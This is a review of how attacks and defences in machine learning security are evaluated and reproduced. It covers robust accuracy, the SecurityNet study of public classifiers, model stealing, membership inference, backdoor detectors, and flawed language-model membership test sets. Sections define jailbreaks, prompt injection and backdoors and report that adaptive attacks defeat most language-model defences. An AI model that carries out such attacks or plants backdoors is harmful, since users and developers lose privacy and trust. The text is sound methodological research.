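# Reproducibility of attack and defence evaluations in machine learning security

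## The parts of a security evaluation and what it means to reproduce one

Machine learning security, or adversarial machine learning, is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks. Most papers in the field claim that an attack or a defence works. To test the claim, researchers attack a trained model, called the target model, and count how often the attack succeeds. In a taxonomy of the field, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reported more than 11,000 papers since 2021 and found that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes their results "routinely incomparable".

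Suppose a paper reports that a defence keeps an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, 50% accurate under attack. Another team tests the same defence and gets 20%. Many things could explain the gap. The second team may have attacked a different target model, perhaps a copy it trained itself because the authors never released their weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Its training recipe, meaning the data, optimiser, learning rate, stopping point and every other training choice, may have differed from the original in some detail the paper left out. Or the models may have been identical and the second team's attack stronger. Its test settings may have let the attacker change each pixel twice as much. The teams may have used different rules to score pictures that the model got wrong before any attack. Either team's code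 may also contain a mistake.

### What each attack does and when it succeeds

Neither figure means much without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, add a fourth element, the strategy by which the attacker uses knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, and black-box if the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Defenders may keep a small, replaceable secret such as a key, but Carlini and colleagues say they should assume the attacker knows how the defence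 works.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model to cause an error. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attack succeeds if the change stays within the threat model's limit and the model gives a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker chose.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, and succeeds if the model's general accuracy drops or if the model makes errors on inputs picked in advance. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that ties a pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to an output the attacker chooses. It succeeds if inputs carrying the pattern produce that output. Researchers usually also check that the model behaves normally on other inputs, because obvious errors would expose the attack.

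In membership inference, a privacy attack, the attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Success means guessing better than chance, and stricter tests count how many members the attacker identifies while mislabelling very few non-members. Scoring the guesses requires knowing which records were in the training data. Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, uses queries to recover a model's architecture or parameters. NIST considers an exact copy unachievable, so success usually means a copy that performs about as well at the same task.

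Language models introduced further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce, and it succeeds when the model produces the restricted content. Prompt injection adds instructions to the model's input to override those of the application's developer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read, and the victim is often the user. The attack succeeds if the system does what the third party wanted, such as forwarding private messages.

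A successful attack is much easier to recognise on a classifier than on a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an adversarial image only has to differ slightly from the original and receive a wrong label, and a computer can check both. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and text inputs have no natural equivalent of the limit on pixel changes. A model that repeats harmful text typed in by the attacker has, strictly speaking, produced harmful content, but this reveals no new weakness. A judge has to decide such cases, and it can be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model.

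### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within set limits. For a classifier *f* and *n* test inputs *x* with correct labels *y*:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

*D* measures the distance between the original input and the altered one, ε is the largest distance allowed, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is the worst case, so an input scores 1 only if the model labels every permitted variant of it correctly. For images, *D* is commonly the largest change to any single pixel value, with a limit such as 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues use an expected worst-case loss, which equals one minus robust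 accuracy if the loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one.

For realistic models nobody can usually compute that minimum, because there are far too many variants to check. Researchers run an attack instead, which searches for a damaging variant. An attack can overlook one that exists, but it cannot find one that does not, so accuracy under attack never falls below the true robust accuracy. A certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an input will alter its label, errs in the other direction. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe how the two bracket the truth:

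$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

The gap between the certified and attack-based bounds on robustness is often wide, and most certification methods either fail to scale to large datasets or require a lot of computation. In practice, researchers rely on the attack-based bound.

If both teams attacked the same weights, under the same limits and with the same scoring, the 50% and 20% results do not conflict. Both are upper bounds on the model's robustness, so the lower one is the better estimate, and averaging them would be a mistake. But if the team that reported 20% trained its own copy of the model, its result is an upper bound on the robustness of a different model, and the original claim may still stand.

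Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack reaches its stated goal. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly, and this choice changes the denominator. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly before an attack and 50 after it, the attack caused 30 new errors among those 80, a success rate of 37.5%. Counting every wrong label after the attack would instead give 50 out of 100, or 50%.

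For a language model the usual formula is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(R_i;P_i)$$

where *P* is a test request, *R* the model's response, and *J* the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the name misleading, because the figure normally gives the share of goals met and leaves open how many tries each goal received. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on a single try, then the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is

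$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Chouldechova and colleagues examined one study that sampled 392 responses per request. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each response, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. So a model can show a success rate of 1% or 98% on the same request, depending on whether the researchers count one try or the best of many. Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison of two success rates only if both estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if the requests and the judge measure what they are supposed to.

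### Why a failed attack proves little

Because robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, attack claims and defence claims need different evidence. One example is enough to show that a model can be fooled, but showing that a defence holds requires ruling out every attack the threat model permits, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues call this a "negative goal". One successful attack refutes a defence claim, but a failed attack may show only that the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues have found that attacks very often fail because of correctable mistakes in applying them. Random testing does not help much either, because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause failure. A system that fails on one in a billion inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million random trials.

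Authors therefore need to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the language-model defences it re-tested, whereas the original papers had reported rates near zero.

An attack refutes a defence's claim only if it stays within the defence's threat model. If a defence paper claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an attack that uses some other measure of distance may be useful to the field, but it does not refute that claim. A single success also shows only that the attack can work on that target, not that it works nine times in ten or on models in general. A paper that makes those broader claims for an attack needs broad evidence, just as a defence paper does.

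### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Confirming the 50% could mean reproducing it, replicating it or showing that it generalises. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from leading security conferences, uses the definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproduction means obtaining consistent results with the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replication means obtaining consistent results in a new study of the same question with its own data. A result generalises if it also appears in other contexts or populations.

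Running the authors' code with their weights and getting about 50% reproduces the result. Getting exactly the same digits would be bit-wise reproduction, which machine learning researchers often don't require because training and testing involve some randomness. Rebuilding the defence from the paper's description and getting about 50% replicates the result. If the defence also helps a different kind of network on different images, it generalises.

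Requiring new data for a replication suits medicine better than machine learning security. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from the top security conferences of 2019 to 2021, 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, so a new team will often use the same test images. It makes sense to count a fresh implementation as a replication even if it uses the same data.

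Other researchers define these words differently, and some swap their meanings. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery used "replicability" for work with the original authors' artefacts (their code, data and trained weights) and "reproducibility" for work with entirely new ones. It revised its definitions in 2020. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers and found that "reproducibility" covered eight separate concerns. Only 16.8% of the papers dealt mainly with whether a different team can get the results from the original code and data. The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to choose reliably between competing models.

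Successfully reproducing a defence evaluation can be almost worthless as evidence of security. If the original attack was weak, running it again will produce the same reassuring 50%, and Olszewski and colleagues warn that a reproduction study carries over errors in the code. Reproduction is useful mainly because it gives other people a fixed target for stronger attacks. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release both the code and the exact model they evaluated. They cite a review of defences from a 2018 conference, in which re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating their security.

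### Self-trained, public and hosted targets

The target largely determines which of these checks another team can make. A self-trained model is one that researchers trained for their own security experiment. They know its training data and procedure, and they can train more copies with one setting changed. Outsiders who lack the weights have to retrain the model, and their copy may not closely match the original.

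A public model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, so two teams can attack the same model. They can also compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. The strongest attacks on classifiers use these gradients. A self-trained model is also public once its authors release the weights, because "self-trained" refers only to where the model came from.

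Researchers can reach a hosted model only through its provider's website or programming interface. Rando and colleagues object that providers update such models silently, so researchers cannot tell which version they tested or whether a behaviour persists. The test also covers any filters on the input or output, so a failed attack may have been stopped by a filter rather than by the model. Apruzzese and colleagues make the same point about deployed machine learning generally, where the model is one component of a larger system and some inputs never reach it.

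A model's name is not enough to identify it, even if the model is public. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chasing Shadows* that one name can cover several snapshots (dated versions) and several levels of quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. They ask authors to record the exact version, for instance by commit identifier, or the date of access. They also warn of a "surrogate fallacy", in which researchers test one model and draw conclusions about another without an experiment to connect them. Researchers do this if they test a small self-trained classifier and draw conclusions about "deployed systems", or test a public language model and draw conclusions about a commercial hosted one, without such an experiment.

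Schwinn and colleagues argue that academic researchers should favour accessible open models over seeking record attack results on proprietary ones, because open release let outsiders check earlier work on classifiers. The argument is sound as far as checking is concerned, but a result on an open model may not carry over to the closed systems that many people use, and only tests on those systems can show whether it does.

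## Results on researchers' own models compared with public models

If an attack's success depends on the target model, results on models that researchers train themselves may not hold for the models people download and use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the main direct test of this in *SecurityNet*. They checked eleven well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing, and in every one the researchers had attacked models they trained from scratch. They then collected 910 public image classifiers and tested attacks and defences on them.

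### The SecurityNet collection

To find public models, Zhang and colleagues picked image datasets from Papers with Code, a site that links papers to code and results, and from Kaggle, which hosts data science competitions, and looked for models trained on them. Many came from standard software libraries. The researchers also searched for models released with papers at ten leading security, machine learning and computer vision conferences over four years. They left out duplicates, files that would not load and models with extremely low accuracy.

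They call 245 of the models "security models", because these came from papers on trustworthy machine learning. The other 665 are "benchmark models", most of which their makers trained to maximise accuracy. The collection covers 42 datasets and 220 architectures, the newest of which dates from 2022. Five datasets matter for the experiments. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, SVHN contains house-number digits, ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and CUB-200-2011 has about 6,000 training photographs of 200 kinds of bird.

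Researchers trained the security models for their own experiments, so the models serve as a sample of self-trained targets. The sample is awkward because most of the models came from work on adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues found no published targets from papers on model stealing or membership inference, so for those two attacks they relied on figures printed in earlier papers and on models built for another purpose.

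Reported accuracy is lower for researchers' own models than for the public benchmark models. On CIFAR-100, the target models in the well-known papers had an average accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 78.5% for the benchmark models. Two more recent papers reported 79% and 77% on CIFAR-10, where the benchmark models reach 92% to 97%. One of the two also reported 20% on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues blame limited tuning, since security researchers often try only one batch size, learning rate and optimiser. There are other possible reasons. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that in many membership experiments, researchers split a dataset into four parts and train the target on only one, because they need the rest for testing and for the attacker's own models. Having less training data makes the target less accurate, even with careful tuning. Researchers who study adversarial examples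 often train on attacked images, which usually reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. The two CIFAR-100 averages may also cover different architectures. Zhang and colleagues separately compared models with matching architectures, and the security models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were still less accurate.

### Model stealing

In the stealing experiment, the attacker sends images to the target, records the probability it gives to each class, and trains a copy to produce the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker half of the target's own training images. For the copy, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small and very common network, for 30 passes over the data. They measured the copy's accuracy on the original task and how often it agreed with the target. The two measures had a correlation of 0.991 across 389 benchmark models, so Zhang and colleagues mostly reported accuracy.

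The model-stealing attack was less effective on harder tasks. Copies of SVHN models kept about 95% of the target's accuracy, and copies of CIFAR-10 models kept about 80%. ImageNet targets had an average accuracy of 73.1%, while their copies averaged only 36.3%. For the largest target, a network with about 145 million parameters, the copy reached 25.6% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet pictures instead of the original training images to steal models trained on the other datasets, the copies' accuracy fell by between 19.0% and 41.7% on average.

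More accurate target models produced less accurate stolen copies. The correlation between target accuracy and copy accuracy was −0.603 on SVHN, −0.693 on CIFAR-10, −0.844 on ImageNet and −0.873 on CIFAR-100. Earlier researchers had also found a negative correlation, but on far fewer models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model stealing is likely to fail against high-performing models.

That conclusion is too strong, because the attack was weak. The copies of CIFAR-10 models reached 74% to 79% accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained the same architecture on about half of CIFAR-10 for a different purpose and got 93.6%. They used a higher starting learning rate, up to 100 passes over the data, and altered versions of each image. So an attacker who held half the training images and their labels would have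 got a more accurate model by ignoring the target and training one in the ordinary way. The stealing results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and a stronger attack might do much better.

The same problem affects the finding on larger copies. An earlier study, *Knockoff Nets*, found that a bigger network makes a better copy. Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the much larger WRN-50 and found that accuracy fell by an average of 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. (These must be relative falls, since the CIFAR-100 copies started below 50%.) But they report only one training schedule and no separate tuning for the larger network. A large network trained from scratch on a few tens of thousands of small images may need a different schedule, so the bigger copies may have been less accurate because they were badly trained.

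*Knockoff Nets* also started its copies from weights already trained on ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues say this is why its attack did better on bird photographs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, also suggests that pre-training may give the attacker a large advantage. Yet 29 of these papers do not mention whether the copy was pre-trained, and only 7 report this for the target. Many of the published results on copy size are therefore hard to compare with each other or with SecurityNet.

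### Why a poor target can reverse the correlation

The security models trained on CIFAR-10 fell into two groups. The more accurate group behaved like the benchmark models, with a correlation of −0.362 between target accuracy and copy accuracy. In the less accurate group (target accuracies of roughly 65% to 80%), the correlation was +0.998. A researcher who tested only the less accurate group would conclude that more accurate models are easier to steal.

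Some arithmetic suggests how this could happen. Let *t* be the target's accuracy and *c* the copy's. Suppose the copy is right on a share *q* of the inputs that the target gets right, and on a share *r* of those that the target gets wrong. Then

$$c = q\,t + r\,(1-t)$$

If *q* and *r* stay about the same across targets, and *q* is larger than *r*, the copy's accuracy rises linearly with the target's. With *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, for example, a target with 65% accuracy gives a copy with 65.5% accuracy, and a target with 80% gives a copy with 76%. The copy also learns the target's mistakes, so a target with fewer mistakes produces a more accurate copy.

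Among strong targets, *t* hardly varies, so changes in *q* matter more. If the better targets are also harder to imitate, *q* falls and the copy gets worse. For example, if *r* stays at 0.2 and *q* drops from 0.83 to 0.76 as target accuracy rises from 93% to 97%, the copy's accuracy falls from 78.6% to 74.3%, about the range that Zhang and colleagues observed.

This fits their observation that many of the less accurate targets had similarly high agreement with their copies while the copies' accuracy varied. It is only a possible explanation, because they did not report *q* or *r*. They also did not train one architecture to several levels of accuracy, which would have shown whether training quality causes the reversal. The less accurate models may share other traits, such as their source or training method.

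"Undertrained" is also a loose description. Zhang and colleagues infer the same positive correlation from an earlier study, *ML-Doctor*, whose target models all had 100% accuracy on their training images but did badly on new ones. More training would not obviously have helped those models.

### Membership inference

For membership inference, Zhang and colleagues tried simple attacks that compare a statistic of the model's output with a threshold, and others that train a small neural network to separate members from non-members. They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. They made the generous assumption that the attacker already held some of the training data, because the models had already been trained and they could not set data aside.

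The best threshold attack reached an AUC of only about 0.565 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the neural-network attack usually did no better than guessing. Earlier papers had reported much higher figures on the same two datasets. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to their target models, which were more accurate and overfitted less, with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. AUC was above 0.8 for almost every model on the bird photographs, where models overfit heavily, but generally below 0.6 on ImageNet.

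Poor target models can also make an attack look weaker. The less accurate security models seemed safer than similarly overfitted benchmark models. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) gives a more controlled example. The attack on its original target, a CIFAR-10 model with 87.9% test accuracy, reached an AUC of 0.603. With a very strong penalty on large weights, test accuracy fell to 59.7% and AUC to 0.501. The penalised model leaks almost nothing because it has learned very little, and nobody would deploy it.

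But an AUC near 0.5 is weak evidence of privacy, because an attack can be close to useless on average and still identify a few people with near certainty. Only stricter tests, which fix a very low false-positive rate such as 0.1% of non-members, would reveal this. LiRA, the Likelihood-Ratio Attack, is among the strongest attacks by those tests. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group the target model's output resembles. SecurityNet did not include LiRA. The need for shadow models is one reason membership tests usually require control over training.

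The choice of attack greatly affects how much membership leakage a test detects. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, Jebreel and Sánchez found that a simple threshold attack had an AUC of 0.600 but identified only 0.097% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, about what guessing would give. LiRA identified 10.3% on the same models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a public vision model fine-tuned on 16 medical images per class. At the same false-positive rate, LiRA identified 54% of members, while ML-Leaks, an attack similar to SecurityNet's neural-network attack, identified 1%. SecurityNet's near-chance results therefore do not show that its CIFAR-10 and SVHN models were private.

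Zhang and colleagues seem to have been right that the earlier target models made the attack look more dangerous than it is. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA with 256 shadow models against targets trained with three recipes. The first copied the original LiRA study. The second added standard measures against overfitting, including more varied image alterations and a larger weight penalty. The third kept those measures and started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

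| Dataset | Training recipe | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original LiRA recipe | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original LiRA recipe | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
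| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting, pre-trained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |

The pre-trained targets also had a different architecture, so their results reflect both changes. The first two recipes are easier to compare. From the first to the second, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by half a percentage point, while the attack's success fell by a factor of almost four. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell slightly and the attack's success fell by a factor of five. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a target is suitable for a privacy test. The first recipe made models far more confident on their training images than on new ones, and LiRA exploits this difference in confidence.

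*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) goes further and concludes that existing attacks pose no meaningful privacy threat to realistic models. It relies partly on the LiRA re-test, so it is not fully independent support. The fine-tuning result, in which a strong attack identified half the members of a small training set, counts against such a broad claim. Pre-training on public data helped in one study but left heavy leakage in the other. This difference may well be due to the amount of private data used afterwards.

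### Backdoor detection

Zhang and colleagues also ran three backdoor detectors on benchmark models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Neural Cleanse inspects the model. It searches for the smallest pattern that would push every image into a given class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. STRIP and NEO examine inputs. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the prediction barely changes, while NEO covers small regions of the input to see whether one of them determines the prediction.

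Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models as backdoored. These rates are far higher than those in the original Neural Cleanse paper, which used self-trained models. STRIP and NEO flagged none of the models. Neural Cleanse also took 802 seconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 32 seconds for STRIP and 18 for NEO.

These results assume that the models had no backdoors, which nobody had certified. Zhang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the quality of models from outside the reputable libraries. They examined the patterns that Neural Cleanse found and judged all of them to be false alarms. One SVHN pattern had the shape of a whole figure 8, so an attacker would have to redraw nearly the entire digit to use it. This is decent evidence against a small hidden patch, but weaker evidence against other kinds of trigger.

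A flagged model can also have a real weakness that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that small patches can act like backdoor triggers in downloaded models with no history of poisoning. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, discusses the same problem and counts an alarm on such a model as a false positive. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect tampering, but the alarm may be correct for a user who wants to know whether a small patch could fool the model.

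Zhang and colleagues tested STRIP and NEO only on clean images, which contain no trigger, so even a backdoored model could have passed. The zeros for these two filters therefore show only that they rarely flag ordinary images, whereas the Neural Cleanse figure is the share of models wrongly flagged as backdoored. Listing all three in one column as "false positive rate" makes them look more comparable than they are.

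SecurityNet also could not measure how many backdoors each detector misses, since it contained no models known to have one, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored perfectly. Later work suggests that misses are a serious problem for Neural Cleanse. In *BadBone* (2026), Neural Cleanse classified all six deliberately backdoored CIFAR-10 models as clean. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse detected conventional backdoors but could not distinguish clean models from ones whose backdoor was trained to succeed less often. Both papers introduce attacks, which look stronger when detectors fail, but a detector can clearly have both many false alarms and many misses.

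Measuring both kinds of error requires models already known to be clean or backdoored, which the TrojAI competition provided. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), a typical round included about 500 clean models and 500 backdoored ones.

High false-alarm rates also occur on models that researchers train themselves. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) introduces a newer detector, which raised false alarms on 12 (25%) of the 48 clean models its authors had trained. Zhang and colleagues compared their Neural Cleanse rates on public models with published rates, so differences in implementation could account for part of the gap. To show that the public models were responsible for the poor result, they would have needed to run the same code with the same settings on clean models they had trained themselves.

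### Testing on public models

The missing control group weakens SecurityNet as a whole. Its main experiments compare new attack results on public models with earlier results on self-trained ones, so the target, attack code and settings all differ. Only the comparison between security and benchmark models holds the attack fixed. It supports a narrower claim than the paper's main one, namely that poorly performing targets can give misleading results. Later controlled membership inference experiments suggest the same.

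Researchers also have practical reasons to use public models. Few security researchers can afford to train large modern networks, or want to spend months tuning a model they only need as a target. Downloading one gives them a model that specialists have already tuned, and access to far more architectures and datasets. Some public models are also part of commercial products. Zhang and colleagues mention Hugging Face transformer models that Amazon offers through SageMaker.

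Testing a detector on more models also makes its false alarms easier to notice. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20.9% of clean models and a researcher tests it on five. If the errors are independent, there is a 31% chance that the researcher sees no false alarms. With dozens of clean models, the researcher would almost certainly see at least one.

A weakness in a public model can also carry over to models built from it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that attackers who knew only the public weights an image classifier was built on could fool it about as well as attackers who knew how it had been fine-tuned. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), attacks still worked after light fine-tuning that left the original weights in place, but they transferred poorly to models in which every weight had been updated. Testing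 a public model therefore seems most informative about models lightly fine-tuned from it.

Testing on more public models does not make up for a weak attack. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that evasion becomes "ineffective on large models". They used the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount. At the largest of three limits on pixel changes, it cut accuracy by 49.1 percentage points on ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 network, and by 16.1 points on the 1,202-layer version. Single-step attacks often fail where attacks that take many small steps succeed, so the result may only show that FGSM works poorly on very deep networks.

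Public models also go out of date. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of security papers on language processing, found that researchers often attacked small self-trained networks or public models such as BERT that are no longer state of the art. CISPA's *SecurityNet* has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues planned to add models twice a year, but its project page still gives the original total of 910. Later studies have tested parts of their argument, but nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on newer models.

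The habits they criticised have persisted in research on model stealing. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 used CIFAR-10 and 21 used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only 8 used CIFAR-100. None attacked a vision transformer, a type of network that had been among the most accurate image classifiers for several years. Attacks generally did better on MNIST than on harder datasets, and one worked on MNIST but failed completely on CIFAR-10.

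For a fair comparison with earlier work, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend attacking the same target model or training a new one to similar performance. Using the same model is much safer, because models with similar accuracy can behave quite differently. In the LiRA re-test, the two CIFAR-10 recipes gave nearly equal accuracy but very different leakage. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a few public models as case studies rather than switching to public models completely, since they accept that some attacks, especially membership inference, need targets the researcher has trained.

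## Security questions that need a purpose-trained model

If security papers had to test public models, some experiments would be impossible. Few developers publish their training data, nobody can guarantee that a downloaded model has no backdoor, and a researcher cannot change how a finished model was trained. The SecurityNet experiments faced the first two problems. To test a claim about training, a researcher has to control the training or rely on someone who did and documented it well.

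### Members and comparable non-members

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fair test of membership inference as a game. The tester flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw a record from the training set or from a set the model never saw. The attack receives the record and some access to the model, and returns a score. After many rounds, the tester can calculate the AUC or the share of members the attack finds at a fixed false-positive rate.

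The result is meaningful only if the two sets come from the same distribution. An attack that learns nothing from the model will then be right half the time, and any higher accuracy must come from the model. If the sets differ, the attack can succeed without using the model. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example in which every training record begins with the same few words, so an attack could be almost perfectly accurate just by looking for those words.

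Researchers who train their own target model can easily get comparable sets of members and non-members by splitting a dataset at random and training on one part. Those who download a language model often have neither its training data nor a matching set of unused text. Many have therefore treated old web pages as likely members, and pages written after the model's training data ended as certain non-members.

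Suppose a test contains 100 encyclopaedia articles from before 2017, all of them members, and 100 from 2023 or later, none of them members.

| | Mentions a year, none after 2022 | Mentions 2023 or later | Mentions no year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 non-members | 5 | 90 | 5 |

Now take a simple rule that calls an article a member if it mentions a year and none of the years is later than 2022. The rule finds 60% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, whereas guessing would find 5%. For a yes-or-no rule like this one,

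$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.60 - 0.05}{2} = 0.775$$

The rule never queries a model, so it would get the same score against a model trained on none of the 200 articles, even though the result looks like a respectable attack.

These numbers are invented, but WikiMIA, a widely used test set, has the same flaw. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried a date rule on it and found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. The best published attack had found 43.2%, even though it had access to a model.

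### How the flaw came to light

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) first raised the problem in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of public language models trained on the Pile, an open text collection. The models they attacked had up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its separate test portion. Across seven kinds of text, no attack reached an AUC above 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub.

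Duan and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and attacks had not changed.

Das and colleagues found the flaw in all eight published test sets they examined. In each one, a "blind" method, which doesn't use the model, beat the best reported attack. Most of these blind methods looked for dates or telltale words. Five of the eight comparisons are below.

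| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (whole books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

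The last gap is tiny, and the comparison does not use identical books because Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg set from its description. When the blind method outperforms an attack, the test set cannot show whether the attack obtained any information from the model.

Matching members and non-members afterwards was very hard. For the Gutenberg set, the researchers had chosen books for both groups with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.997. Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files over the years, but the AUC was still 0.889 after Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book.

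They also tried comparing scientific papers from the month before a model's training data ended with papers from the month after, which brought the word-count classifier down to 0.534, close to chance. But even one month can matter, since Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a marker from one conference's template.

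The flaw spread because researchers shared the test sets. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attack methods evaluated on such data. They re-ran five recent ones, which their inventors had reported as improvements, on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a nearly random split. Neither these nor the older attacks did significantly better than guessing.

A random split also has a problem, because non-members often share text with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia non-members and 76.9% of those in GitHub non-members also appeared in the training data. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUC of a simple attack on Wikipedia text rose from 0.516 to 0.666. They warned that this filter selects unusual texts and so departs from the standard test. Meeus and colleagues confirmed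 the danger when, after similar filtering, their word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.783 on medical papers and 0.860 on GitHub code.

Overlap also makes it unclear what should count as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token (a word or part of a word) in each of a set of training texts. They then tested an attack based on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The attack identified practically none of the altered texts as members, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary non-members. By the usual definition this was correct, because the altered texts were not in the training data. But someone worried about a leaked business plan would probably want a nearly identical copy to count as a member.

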